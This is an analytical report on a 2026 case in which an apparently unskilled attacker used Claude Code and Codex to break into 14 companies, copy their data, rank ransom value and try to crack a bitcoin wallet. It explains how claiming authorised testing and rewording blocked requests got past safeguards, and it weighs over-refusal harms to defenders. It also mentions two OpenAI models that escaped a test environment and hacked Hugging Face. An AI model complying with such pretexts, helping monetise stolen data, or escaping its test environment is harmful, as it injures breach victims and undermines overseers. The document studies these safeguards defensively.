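- invoices, as PDF files
- financial records
- personal data

VPNCentral's similar list also includes administrators' sessions, which, like the stolen Claude logins, can let an intruder in without a password. VPNCentral describes the items as things Claude looked for, so Claude may not have found all of them. Neither article matches the data to particular companies.

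Once a company knows about such a theft, it can undo part of it by changing passwords and cancelling keys, which takes minutes and makes the stolen copies useless. Cloud credentials are especially urgent to replace, because an intruder can use them to open stored files and run machines at the company's expense. A copied database is a more lasting problem, because the company can't get it back and it can include details that customers can't change, such as their dates of birth.

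The invoices could help a criminal send convincing fake bills, because they show who pays whom, how much and when, and what a genuine bill from each supplier looks like.

The press accounts do not give the number of people affected. It could be small or very large, since a company's production database might hold records on a few hundred customers or several million. The researchers could count the records in any databases they recovered, after removing duplicates and test entries. Ahmed writes that the case is not among the worst data breaches in internet history. That is probably right, but the number of companies breached is a poor measure of how severe the case was.

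None of the coverage mentions the attacker deleting or encrypting anything on the companies' systems, as a ransomware gang would. If the attacker only copied data, the companies could have kept working normally without noticing. The copies are hard to trace. If Claude sent the databases to the friend's server, the clean-up removed one copy, but others may still be on the Vultr machine, on the attacker's own computer or on servers that nobody has found. The friend and the researchers may also have some of the victims' data, since they have the attacker's working directory.

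### The "Goldmine" ranking

According to OALABS, the attacker asked about ransom value and called the question "cyber security research". Claude included estimates in its reports on individual break-ins and also wrote an overall ranking, titled "Goldmine", with a projected dollar amount for each company.

The press has not published the ransom amounts, which would be a language model's guesses. A ransom is particularly hard to guess because it depends on what the company can afford, how much publication would hurt it, whether it has insurance and whether its managers are willing to pay criminals. Claude could look up a company's revenue and read the stolen financial records, but it had little information about the other factors.

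It isn't clear what the amounts were meant to measure. OALABS writes of ransom value, HEAL Security of revenue potential per victim, and VPNCentral of the value of the stolen data or access. These can differ widely, since another criminal might pay little for a database that its owner would pay a lot to keep private. Adding up the "Goldmine" figures would not give the total damage, because none of these values reflects a company's loss. That loss includes the cost of investigators, lawyers and lost customers, and can be high even if the attacker earns nothing.

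The ranking of the companies may have been more useful to the attacker than the estimated amounts. If Claude had overestimated every amount tenfold, the ranking would have been the same, and the attacker would still have known where to start.

### The search for a way to profit

The few policy violations in the logs came mostly while the attacker was asking about money. Help Net Security reports that the attacker nevertheless ended up with a list of suggested strategies:

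- **Extortion.** The criminal threatens to publish or sell the data unless the company pays.
- **Sale of access or data.** Another criminal takes over the work and the risk. An access broker sells the way into a company, and other sellers offer the data itself.
- **Business email compromise.** The criminal poses as a supplier or a manager by email and persuades an employee to pay money into the wrong account. Stolen invoices and a working email password both make this easier.
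- **Direct theft.** The criminal moves money out of accounts or wallets that the break-in has opened up.

These are the standard ways to profit from a break-in, and anyone could find them in a security company's public reports. Carrying them out is harder, because extortion requires someone who can negotiate, a sale requires a buyer who will trust a newcomer, and email fraud requires a bank account that can receive stolen money.

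The attacker in the data-extortion case that Anthropic reported in 2025 got further. According to VPNCentral, the case involved at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and the attacker used Claude Code to analyse the stolen data and write ransom notes. None of the articles on the OALABS case mentions a ransom note or any contact with a victim.

### The bitcoin wallet

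The attacker tried direct theft at least once. According to HEAL Security's article, the target was a node on the Lightning Network, a system for fast and cheap bitcoin payments. Pairs of users lock bitcoin into shared "channels" and pass payments along chains of these channels, so most payments never have to go on bitcoin's main ledger. A node is a computer that takes part in this network. It keeps the secret keys needed to spend its owner's bitcoin in a password-protected wallet database.

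The attacker copied the encrypted database but never recovered the password needed to decrypt the keys and transfer the bitcoin. Kashif describes the attempted theft as a failure.

The node reportedly held about 69.71 bitcoin, and Kashif values the target at $4 million, or about $57,000 a coin. A news digest of 8 August, which included ThreatCluster's *Critical BTCPay Server Vulnerability Leads to Theft of Lightning Node Funds* (2026), had bitcoin rising towards $65,000. At that price the same coins would be worth about $4.5 million. The August price is only a rough check, because the attacker copied the wallet some time before mid-June and the press accounts don't give the date. If Kashif rounded to the nearest million, the $4 million figure fits any price between about $50,200 and $64,600. The valuation is plausible, but it is too imprecise to show when the theft took place.

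It is also unclear how much of the bitcoin a thief could have taken. A Lightning channel can hold money from both users, and public directories list the total capacity of a node's channels, including the other users' share. If the figure of 69.71 bitcoin came from such a directory, the owner's share may have been well below $4 million. If it came from the node's own records, the owner may have had the full amount.

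To find the password, the attacker had Claude design a system that would split the guessing among 14 machines the attacker had already broken into. Each machine would turn its share of the possible passwords into decryption keys and check whether any of them opened the wallet. HEAL Security's article describes the design but doesn't make clear whether all 14 machines ran it.

Fourteen equally fast machines can try a list of passwords in a fourteenth of the time one machine would take, but that doesn't make up for even one extra character in a random password. An English-language keyboard can type 95 different characters, so each added character multiplies the number of possibilities by 95. Wallet programs are also usually designed to make each guess slow, and ordinary web servers rarely have the graphics processors that are best for guessing passwords.

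For comparison, Gizmodo reported on a man who had locked himself out of his own bitcoin wallet. He tried roughly 3.5 trillion password combinations on rented graphics processors for about $15, and none of them worked. A search of that size would cover all of the roughly 735 billion random six-character passwords, but only 5% of the roughly 70 trillion with seven characters. The cost for the node's wallet could be very different, because some wallets make each guess slower than others. Even so, renting processors might have been a better option than linking 14 stolen servers.

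Guessing was worth a try, since many people choose predictable passwords. But the man in Gizmodo's story says he finally got in with Claude's help, after it searched the files from his old college computer and found an earlier backup of the wallet. Claude also searched for passwords on the machines it broke into for the attacker. Apparently it did not find the wallet password there, though it might have if the node's owner had left it in a file.

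The password may not have been the only way to get the money. In the August thefts that ThreatCluster describes, attackers used a flaw in payment software to steal credential files from Lightning nodes and drained the funds without breaking any encryption. This is possible because a running node has already unlocked its wallet and will make payments for anyone who presents the right credential. The attacker in the OALABS case may not have had that option, since the database could have been a backup on another machine. But if the node was running and accessible, a more experienced thief might have been able to take the funds this way.

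The attacker, or anyone else with a copy of the database, can keep guessing for as long as they like. The owner can stop this by moving the coins to a new wallet with new keys, but would have to know about the theft first.

### Fourteen companies and fourteen machines

The attacker planned to use 14 computers to guess a password. The articles give no reason to think that these correspond to the 14 companies, and one company can own several computers.

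HEAL Security's article adds that the 14 machines included "government servers". If both terms are accurate, at least two of the machines didn't belong to the 14 companies. But the same article refers to "at least 14 different organizations" where OALABS refers to companies, and a researcher might use "companies" loosely to include government bodies. In that case the two groups could overlap completely.

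If "companies" is accurate, the attacker broke into at least 15 organisations, because at least one government body was also a victim. If the groups don't overlap and each machine had a different owner, there were 28 or more victims, some of whom may have been private individuals. The personal servers Kashif mentions might be among the 14 machines. OALABS could settle this by comparing the machine addresses in the password-guessing plan with its list of companies.

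Press reports describe only one use of the government servers, which was to supply computing power for an attack on somebody else's wallet. It is unclear whether the attacker also copied data from them, or which country or level of government they belonged to. "Government server" could mean anything from a ministry's mail system to a public library's website.

### Whether anyone made money

The session logs are good evidence that the attacker took data and wanted to profit from it, because they record Claude copying the data and the attacker asking how to make money from it. But Help Net Security reports that nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker sold the data, collected a ransom or stole any funds. TechRadar's story, which is based on Help Net Security's, says more broadly that OALABS found no evidence of a sale on the dark web or of extortion. Help Net Security refers only to the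 logs, so TechRadar's wording is not evidence that the researchers searched criminal markets for the data.

The logs might not show a sale even if one took place. Criminals usually deal with buyers through forums and messaging apps, and those conversations would not appear in an agent's session history. Codex had refused to help navigate the dark web, so the attacker may have had to do that by hand.

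The attacker may have made little or nothing. They asked Codex how access brokers work, which someone with a regular buyer would not need to do, and they applied for jobs, which someone with a large ransom would have less reason to do. Both are weak evidence, because the attacker could have done these things early on and found a buyer later. They could also still sell any data they have kept, though it will lose value as the companies change their passwords.

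The victims may have lost money even if the attacker earned nothing. A company that learns of such a break-in has to find out what the intruder did, replace its credentials, check its other systems and possibly inform its customers. The press coverage contains no estimate of these costs.

It also doesn't mention whether anyone warned the victims. OALABS had the information to do so, since the attacker's files recorded which companies Claude had got into and how. Researchers who find such files often contact the victims privately or through a national cybersecurity agency, and they don't always write about it, so the companies may well know. If nobody told them, some may still be using passwords that are in the attacker's files.

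Many countries require companies to report thefts of personal data. The European Union's data protection law, for example, normally requires a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. Some of the 14 companies may already have published breach notices, but an outsider would have trouble connecting them to this case. Such notices usually give the date and the kind of data but not the intruder's tools, and the companies may not have known that Claude was involved.

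## Why the safeguards rarely stopped the work

OALABS found only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, nine from Claude and one from Codex. The researchers expected readers to ask why the safeguards hadn't prevented the break-ins, so they gave these figures before describing the hacking.

Blocks were rare, even after allowing for harmless sessions. If the ten blocks fell in ten different sessions and there were exactly 1,000 sessions, they affected 1% of the total. The share would be lower if there were more sessions or if several blocks fell in one session. If the total includes the developer's harmless sessions, leaving them out would raise the share, because website projects should seldom trigger a safeguard. If a fifth of the sessions were the developer's, the attacker's share would be ten in 800, or 1.25%, and if half were, it would be 2%. Leaving out the attacker's own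 harmless sessions, such as the work on a résumé, would raise the figure a little more.

What the logs record as a violation matters more. A commercial model usually has two kinds of protection. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, which it does in ordinary prose. Separate programs, called classifiers, also read the conversation and can stop it if they rate it as dangerous. According to OpenAI's safety guidance, as reported by VPNCentral, the company trains Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and runs automated monitors to detect suspicious activity.

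Codex refused at least three requests but logged only one policy violation, so at least two refusals had no violation entry. Claude presumably also refused some requests without logging a violation, but the press accounts don't count either agent's refusals. Someone with the logs could count them by reading the models' replies, which takes longer than searching for violation entries.

Claude's nine violations to Codex's one don't show that Claude was stricter, because Claude also did nearly all the work. Codex had the higher rate if it ran fewer than a tenth of the sessions. It may well have, given how little the attacker used it, but one violation is too few for a meaningful rate. The refusals are somewhat better evidence that Codex was harder to misuse, but they don't allow a fair comparison either, because the attacker gave the two agents different jobs.

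### Where the blocks fell

Help Net Security reports that most of the ten blocks, so at least six, concerned ways to profit from the stolen data. At most four concerned the surveying, the break-ins or the copying of data. Unless one block covered several targets, the attacker got into at least ten of the 14 companies without a logged block along the way.

The safeguards seldom intervened at those earlier stages because the attacker presented the work as authorised testing, which the models could not check.

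Questions about profit don't fit that story, because a tester is paid by the client and has no reason to look for a buyer for the client's data. Both agents often recognised this, although Claude still produced the "Goldmine" ranking.

A block at that point came too late for the victims, since Claude had already copied their data. But several blocks on one account, all about selling stolen data, would be a good reason for the AI company to check what else that account had been doing. It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI ever did.

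Kashif describes one request that Claude kept refusing. The attacker wanted to steal data from the online accounts of an individual and that person's family, and Claude objected that authorised red-team exercises don't target specific people. That objection is a little too broad, because real exercises often try to trick named employees. But an employer can only authorise attacks on systems it controls, which don't include the private accounts of its employees or their relatives, so no client could have given permission for this.

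flyingpenguin claims that rewording a blocked request "worked every time", which can't be right if Kashif's account is correct. Help Net Security's version, that it worked in most cases, leaves room for the exception.

### Old models and current rules

OALABS identifies the models as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, but at least one online summary lists Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5. OALABS is the more reliable source because its researchers read the logs. Both could be right, though, because the attacker was active for months and Claude Code lets users change models. OALABS also mentions the versions only in the sentence that counts the violations, so other sessions may have used other models.

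These models were already out of date when the case became public. flyingpenguin counted three generations between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, apparently counting each point release as a generation. Anthropic has since released Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and several versions of Fable, a more capable model, so the gap is now wider.

The ten violations are poor evidence of how often current models would block the same person, for a few reasons:

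- Developers retrain each model, and a new version may decline requests that the old one accepted, or the reverse.
- A company can change its classifiers without changing the model. A test of Opus 4.5 today might therefore give a different result from the one in the logs.
- Newer models are better at hacking. If they blocked the same share of requests, the requests they accepted could do more harm.

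Anthropic's current rules are quite different from those the attacker seems to have faced. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the Claude Code documentation as of November. The Fable models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 run with classifiers that react mainly to cybersecurity and biology. If a classifier flags a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 as cybersecurity-related, Claude Code reruns it on the older Opus 4.8 and stays on that model for the rest of the session unless the user switches back manually. Anthropic lists penetration testing and writing exploits among the affected tasks.

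Much of what this attacker asked for falls into those two categories. If the classifiers go by the kind of task, they could flag such requests without assessing whether the user is telling the truth. The user would lose access to the strongest model but might still get an answer. This approach makes sense if Anthropic is mainly worried about what only its newest models can do. As Kashif notes, the company has warned that Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards.

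It may do less against this kind of attack. Opus 4.8 is a later version of Opus 4.5, the model used to break into the 14 companies, and it isn't on Cornelißen's list of models with these classifiers. It is trained to refuse harmful requests and may have other protections, so it could well be stricter than Opus 4.5. But it is probably capable enough to carry out an intrusion that relies on known vulnerabilities, so the outcome would depend on how it responds to the requests.

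OpenAI's rules are harder to state precisely. Its guidance for Codex, as VPNCentral summarises it, treats cybersecurity as "dual-use", meaning that the same abilities help defenders and attackers, so it targets clearly malicious requests rather than the whole subject. That leaves a lot of room for judgement about which requests are clearly malicious.

The AI companies could measure the change by giving the attacker's prompts to current models and counting the refusals. OALABS could try this too, if it were willing to risk its accounts. The test would show whether the attacker's first attempts still get past the safeguards. It would be less informative about a full session, because each prompt depends on what the agent has just found, and a determined person would adapt to the new refusals.

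### The case against stricter refusals

An obvious response to these logs is to make the models refuse more. The researchers oppose this, both in Frankoff's editor's note and in the views that Help Net Security reports. Their argument has four steps:

1. Legitimate testers make the same requests as criminals.
2. Even people have trouble telling the two apart, so models can't be expected to.
3. Broader refusals would therefore hit many defenders.
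4. Attackers would lose little, because they can turn to older or less restrictive models.

In the note, Frankoff words the objection fairly narrowly, opposing more false alarms over legitimate red-team work. That leaves room for safeguards that catch criminals without causing many false alarms, and some of the best replies to the argument are proposals for such safeguards.

### Checking who is asking

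Help Net Security points out that thousands of security professionals truthfully describe their work every day in the same terms this attacker used.

When honest users far outnumber criminals, even a fairly accurate filter makes most of its mistakes on honest users. Suppose one in every 1,000 security-related sessions is criminal, and a filter stops 90% of the criminal sessions and 5% of the legitimate ones. In a million sessions, it would stop 900 criminal ones and 49,950 legitimate ones, or about 55 legitimate sessions for each criminal one. These figures are invented and the real ones could be much better or worse, but the problem remains as long as criminals are a small minority.

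An AI company could avoid much of this by checking who the user is instead of guessing from the request. It would refuse risky security work by default and allow it for people who had proved their identity and profession. Anthropic already restricts its Mythos model in a similar way. According to Kashif, only certain technology companies can use it.

Such a check might have stopped this attacker. The Claude installation on the friend's server came from a web developer, who would have had no particular reason to apply for permission to do security work. An anonymous beginner who applied would probably have failed the check.

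But the attacker collected other people's installations, and an account with special permission would be worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys in a campaign against multiple victims. An identity check at sign-up doesn't stop someone who steals the account later. The company could limit the permission to registered machines or ask for a fresh login before risky work, though this would inconvenience legitimate users.

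Confirming a tester's identity also doesn't show that the target authorised the test, because a qualified tester can attack a company that never hired them. A genuine contract would show authorisation, but a model can't tell whether a contract is forged, so the AI company would need staff to call the client.

Part of this could be automated. Many web services make customers prove that they control a domain by placing a code on it, and an AI company could require the same before an agent tests that domain. An intruder who had already taken over the server could also place the code, so the check would be most useful before the first break-in. It would also complicate some legitimate testing. A tester may have to examine hundreds of addresses, some of which belong to the client's hosting company, and a client may not want its technical staff to know about the test.

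The people most likely to lose out from an identity check are those without an employer or certificate to show, including students, hobbyists and independent researchers, some of whom find serious flaws. The check therefore shifts part of the burden of refusals from established professionals to newcomers, though fewer people would bear it.

### Looking at more than one request

OALABS's remark about who pays for the report supports the second step and goes back to its earlier work on a leaked manual from Conti, a ransomware gang. Help Net Security goes further and suggests that it may be impossible to draw a reliable line.

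That is persuasive for a single command, but less so for several months of activity. The researchers seem to have had no trouble recognising the attacker as a criminal, because they had the whole working directory, which included stolen databases from unrelated companies and questions about how to sell them. They also knew the server belonged to a friend who hadn't agreed to any of it.

An AI company receives the user's prompts and whatever output the agent sends back to the model, though it can't see everything on the user's machine. If most of this work went through one account, the company could have seen its user attack more than a dozen organisations, ask what their data would fetch in ransom, and plan to guess a wallet password on other people's machines. Each of these might have an innocent explanation, but together they would be very hard to explain as authorised exercises.

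Unlike refusing individual requests, monitoring a whole account doesn't have to interrupt honest users while they work, and it can wait for better evidence. But it reacts more slowly, so it wouldn't protect the first few victims. It would protect later ones only if the AI company closed the account in time and the attacker couldn't continue with another. This attacker had spare copies of Claude, possibly with working logins, so the same campaign might have looked to Anthropic like several smaller ones by different customers.

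Waiting for a second flag wouldn't eliminate false alarms either. In the invented example, if the company acted only after two flags and the flags were independent, it would catch 81% of the criminals and 0.25% of the other users. Per million users, that is 810 criminals and about 2,500 honest users, or roughly three honest users for each criminal instead of 55. But the flags wouldn't be independent. A professional security tester would trigger them week after week for the same reason, so the second flag would add little information.

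Wrongly closing an account also harms the user more than wrongly refusing a request, because it can take away their main working tool rather than just waste some time. A company that relies on this kind of monitoring would need people to review the cases and a way for users to appeal. Review would also reduce privacy, since reviewers would be reading professionals' confidential work for their clients.

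### What the blocks have cost defenders

The evidence OALABS published for the third step was mostly its researchers' own trouble with false alarms, including the blocks they met while building ASF Triage. flyingpenguin contrasts this with how easily the attacker worked. But OALABS doesn't name the model it used, and a newer one could have had stricter safeguards than the attacker's Opus 4.5.

A much better example came a month later, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its security team first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the record of the intruder's actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. The requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them.

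Hugging Face didn't name those models, and neither did Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) four days later. A later article, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The company says it used that model to finish in hours what would usually take days.

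The safeguards delayed the investigation but didn't prevent it. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the delay lasted. It also saw an advantage in the local model, which kept the attack data, including credentials, on the company's own systems. It recommends that other defenders prepare such a model before they need one, and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

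Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do this because running AI models is its business. A hospital or a small online shop might have neither the hardware nor anyone who could set it up over a weekend. Such an organisation could benefit from an identity check, but only if it had applied for one before the attack.

The case is weaker evidence about attackers. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the security chief Randolph Barr contrasts an attacking agent that had "zero usage restrictions" with a defender whom the safeguards blocked. The attacker was a pair of OpenAI's own models that had got out of a test environment, and OpenAI had reduced their cybersecurity guardrails for the test, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. No criminal had evaded any safeguards, so the incident can't show how easily criminals evade them.

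The complaints in autumn 2026 concerned reverse engineering, Frankoff's profession. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made it easy to point Claude Code or Codex at a household device and have the agent extract and read the device's software. People used it to put new operating systems on smart TVs, revive abandoned gadgets and remove ads. On 10 November, Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that the AI companies' safeguards were hindering this work.

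VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) collects several of the cases. Claude Code users complained that it refused to decompile programs, or turn finished software back into something a person can read. Some Codex users lost their accounts. One had worked on Samsung TVs and put the loss at about $500, and another had held the account for four years. A third developer kept the account but got a warning for "Cyber Abuse" after a security review of their own code.

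These are users' own accounts of what they were doing, and people whose requests went through had no reason to post about it, so the accounts don't show how common the problem was. For Codex, though, OpenAI largely conceded the point. Its engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI was fixing them, and that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex". *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (Puri, 2026) also reports that OpenAI called them accidental. The company hasn't said how many accounts it closed by mistake or whether the owners will get them back.

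Cornelißen found no official ban on reverse engineering at Anthropic either, and attributes the trouble to the classifiers. Some of the complaints about Claude may instead stem from a separate restriction on copying games, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports alongside users' complaints that Opus 5.5 blocks reverse engineering. But Matt Brown, a penetration tester quoted by VPNLab.io, says every such block he has seen fell into the "cyber" category. He suspects the companies are under pressure not to help criminals and keep their filters fairly strict.

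The researchers had predicted this kind of harm, and it seems to have happened to at least some people. The complaints also suggest that the safeguards now react to some work they used to let through. But this evidence doesn't show how many criminals the same safeguards stopped. Criminals rarely complain in public about losing an account, so the harm from strict safeguards is much easier to see than the benefit.

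### Whether attackers would switch

OALABS thinks someone could probably repeat everything in its report with a less restrictive model, such as the Chinese open-weight model Kimi. flyingpenguin is more confident and writes that Qwen 3.6 on the attacker's own hardware would have achieved the same result. Neither describes testing these models on the attacker's tasks, so both claims are informed guesses.

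Some criminals are interested in open models. Check Point Research found forum users recommending them on private machines to avoid monitoring, and sharing a table of assistants without restrictions. But the hackers whose logs Cisco Talos collected used mostly closed commercial models, Axios reports. If open models were as good and convenient, more of these hackers would probably have switched already.

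This is a weaker answer than it first appears, because those hackers also got around the commercial safeguards easily and so had little reason to leave commercial services. Their habits don't show what they would do if the safeguards were strict. The logs may also be unrepresentative, because Talos could only study hackers who had accidentally exposed their files, and those hackers may have been less careful than the ones who avoid commercial services.

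Switching to an open model takes some effort. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that using a very capable one requires a program that gives the model suitable tools and a lot of computing power, as well as the downloaded files. The servers the attacker had taken over only had to run the agent programs, and were probably far too weak to run a large open model.

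Attackers don't have to run the model themselves. Many companies sell access to open models over the internet, and coding agents that work with them are freely available. A beginner who could move whole installations between servers could probably set this up too, perhaps with instructions from a chatbot. The hosting company could monitor its customers, as Anthropic does, but might not try as hard.

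The last two steps of the researchers' argument partly conflict. Stricter refusals do defenders little harm if they can easily switch models, but if switching is difficult, the refusals would also hold back many attackers. The argument works best if switching is harder for defenders than for attackers. That may sometimes be the case, such as when an employer prohibits Chinese models or an investigator has only hours to find a replacement, but Hugging Face and Brown both managed to switch. Brown used GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on a propane tank, and is now buying hardware to run more models at home. An unskilled attacker without such hardware might find switching harder than either of them did.

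When an attacker uses a commercial service, the provider can close the account, warn victims and help the police. No provider can do this if the attacker switches to a model on a private machine. Refusals that drive criminals away from commercial services may therefore make them harder to catch, which is another reason to prefer quiet monitoring for users already under suspicion.

Refusals that attackers can eventually avoid may still be useful if they cause a delay. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. If a new closed model can find unknown flaws, restricting it gives software makers those months to find and fix the flaws before criminals have an equally good model. Refusals may also discourage people who would try an attack if it took two words but not if it took a week of preparation.

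The 14 companies would probably have gained little from the extra months. The attacker relied on known vulnerabilities, some of them years old, and companies that still hadn't patched them were unlikely to do so during a short delay. Open models have also had most of a year since the attacks began to catch up with Opus 4.5, so any delay its safeguards could have provided for this kind of intrusion may already be over.

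## Whether the case shows that AI replaces hacking skill

OALABS's conclusion about skill is more careful than most of the headlines. In a passage quoted by Help Net Security, the researchers write that the attacker "did not need to be an expert operator" and only had to frame the prompts correctly. They add that much of the planning and hands-on technical work came from the agent, which made up for abilities the attacker "appeared to lack". They credit the agent with much, but not all, of the work and present the attacker's lack of skill as an inference.

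Help Net Security thinks the case bears out old warnings that AI agents could lower the skill floor, the least expertise a person needs to carry out a given kind of attack. For that to follow, four things have to be true:

1. The attacker was unskilled.
2. The break-ins succeeded.
3. The agents did the parts that take skill.
4. The attacker could not have managed without them.

The logs are decent evidence for every point except the last, on which they contain almost nothing. If an unskilled person breaks into a company with Claude's help, that kind of attack now requires no more skill than that person has. But it may have required just as little ten years ago.

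### How unskilled the attacker was

The researchers inferred a lack of skill from vague prompts and careless mistakes. Other cases suggest that neither is a reliable sign.

One operator whose logs Cisco Talos studied was building a system to send bulk email, and gave the AI instructions as short as "u do it". Talos still rated this person as intermediate to advanced at running mail systems and novice to intermediate at software development. The prompts were short because the operator wanted the AI to do the programming. Careless operators can also be capable. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who exposed the address of their own staging server and several access tokens, but also ran a system that had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secret keys.

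A person's questions are a better indication of skill than the length of their prompts. Another operator in the Talos study knew the standard penetration-testing tools but kept asking how to run the code the AI had written, and needed an explanation of cookies, which even an expert in a hurry wouldn't ask for. In the OALABS case, the published questions of this kind are about how access brokers make money and whether processes on the attacker's own machines were suspicious. They suggest that the attacker was new to crime and had gaps in their knowledge of ordinary system administration, which fits the researchers' view but doesn't prove it. A list of every basic technical question in the logs would be much better evidence.

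Talos's analysts often rate an operator's skill at running operations separately from their skill at writing software. The OALABS attacker took over other people's servers, moved whole agent installations between them and kept going for months, although Claude helped with some of this. A fair guess is that the attacker was a novice developer who was somewhat better at running operations.

### How much skill the break-ins took

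The researchers had the raw output and stolen files, so most or all of the 14 break-ins were probably real. How impressive they were depends on how well the companies had protected themselves.

The closest parallel is a campaign that Amazon's security team investigated. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low-to-medium technical ability. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this actor used commercial AI services to help get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The actor found management pages open to the internet and logged in with weak passwords. AWS did not see the actor exploit any flaws in the firewalls themselves.

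The actor did less well inside the victims' networks. They stole complete password databases from several organisations, but largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. In their notes, the actor blamed these failures on patched services, closed ports and flaws that didn't affect the target's software version. When a network was well protected, the actor usually moved on to an easier one.

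AWS adds that the FortiGate actor could not compile attack code, fix it when it failed or improvise. Claude did at least some of this for the OALABS attacker, removing one of the obstacles that stopped that actor. But an agent can't exploit a flaw that the victim has fixed, so both attackers still depended on finding badly maintained systems.

Some break-ins take hardly any skill. Cisco Talos found a list of 814 accessible copies of a file-sharing program on the server of someone who hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. Most of the copies still had the default password. That person used AI for other work, but the recovered conversations don't connect AI to the mining tools. Any of the 14 companies that used default passwords would have been just as easy to enter.

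An AI agent may also carry out much of an attack but leave the decisive step to a person. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agent looked for targets, fetched attack tools and launched attacks without human help. The confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work. Nobody has reported the OALABS attacker taking over in this way, so the agents in that case probably did most of the skilled work.

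### What the attacker could have done without an agent

Unskilled people were breaking into computers long before language models. Security professionals call them "script kiddies" because they run attack programs that other people wrote. Metasploit, a free toolkit from 2003, packages attack code for many known vulnerabilities. The user picks an attack, enters the target's address and runs it. Experts also use ready-made tools. According to Anthropic, the state-sponsored group in its November 2025 case relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools and wrote software mainly to connect them to Claude.

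With a toolkit like this and some patience, the OALABS attacker might have got into a few of the 14 companies. The hard part would have been choosing the right tool and knowing what to do when it failed.

There is no record of the attacker trying to break into companies without an agent. The session logs begin when the agent starts, so they don't cover what the attacker had managed before. Command histories or tools from before the theft of the first Claude installation might help show that, if the attacker kept any.

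Controlled experiments are the next best evidence. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted hacking challenges, half with AI models and half without. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Three of the challenges were complete attacks, in which each step depended on the one before.

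Access to AI made surprisingly little difference to whether people completed an attack. The gains were generally not statistically significant, which means chance could explain them. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among people with a technical background. Novices gained most on the opening questions. The researchers call this "onboarding", because the AI seems to have given people enough basic knowledge or motivation to continue.

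A few months later, the same team reported a very different result after giving the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

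They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what both novices and technical users had failed to do with chatbots in 2025. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. This is the best available support for the idea that the agent made the difference in the OALABS case. The attacker used Opus 4.5 as an agent, and that model came out between Opus 4.1, which was used in the trial, and Opus 4.6, which was used in the retest.

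The retest still doesn't provide the missing comparison, because it included no novices, only researchers who typed simple prompts. A beginner might not recognise a hung process or know when to restart it. The team changed both the models and how it used them, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more. The challenges also had known solutions and no defenders. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so the costs may be slightly lower than they would be for fresh systems.

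*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of 2,299 chat messages between hacking competition participants and an AI assistant, is less encouraging for beginners. Many teams had planned to cooperate with the assistant but handed it whole tasks once they were under time pressure. Whether this helped depended strongly on their expertise, partly because experts put more technical detail in their prompts. The OALABS attacker also handed over whole tasks and gave very little detail.

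IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from them, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. If teams chose whether to use agents, those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways too. Competitions also set puzzles at several levels of difficulty, whereas a criminal can skip hard targets and look for an easy one.

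A better experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could rebuild the weak systems described in the attacker's logs, mix them with properly patched ones, and recruit beginners to attack them. Half would get Claude Code, and the other half would get a search engine and the usual free tools. The difference in how many systems each group broke into would be a direct estimate of how much the agent helps. The beginners would need weeks rather than an afternoon, since persistence seems to have been one of this attacker's strengths and a short test could understate the agent's contribution.

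Persistence matters partly because models refuse some requests. In the trial, half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. OALABS's account suggests that getting past refusals takes little technical knowledge.

### Why the public cases are a skewed sample

The public knows about this attacker, and many others who use AI, because they were careless. AWS found the FortiGate actor's plans and tools on a publicly accessible server. Cisco Talos built its study on files that hackers had left exposed.

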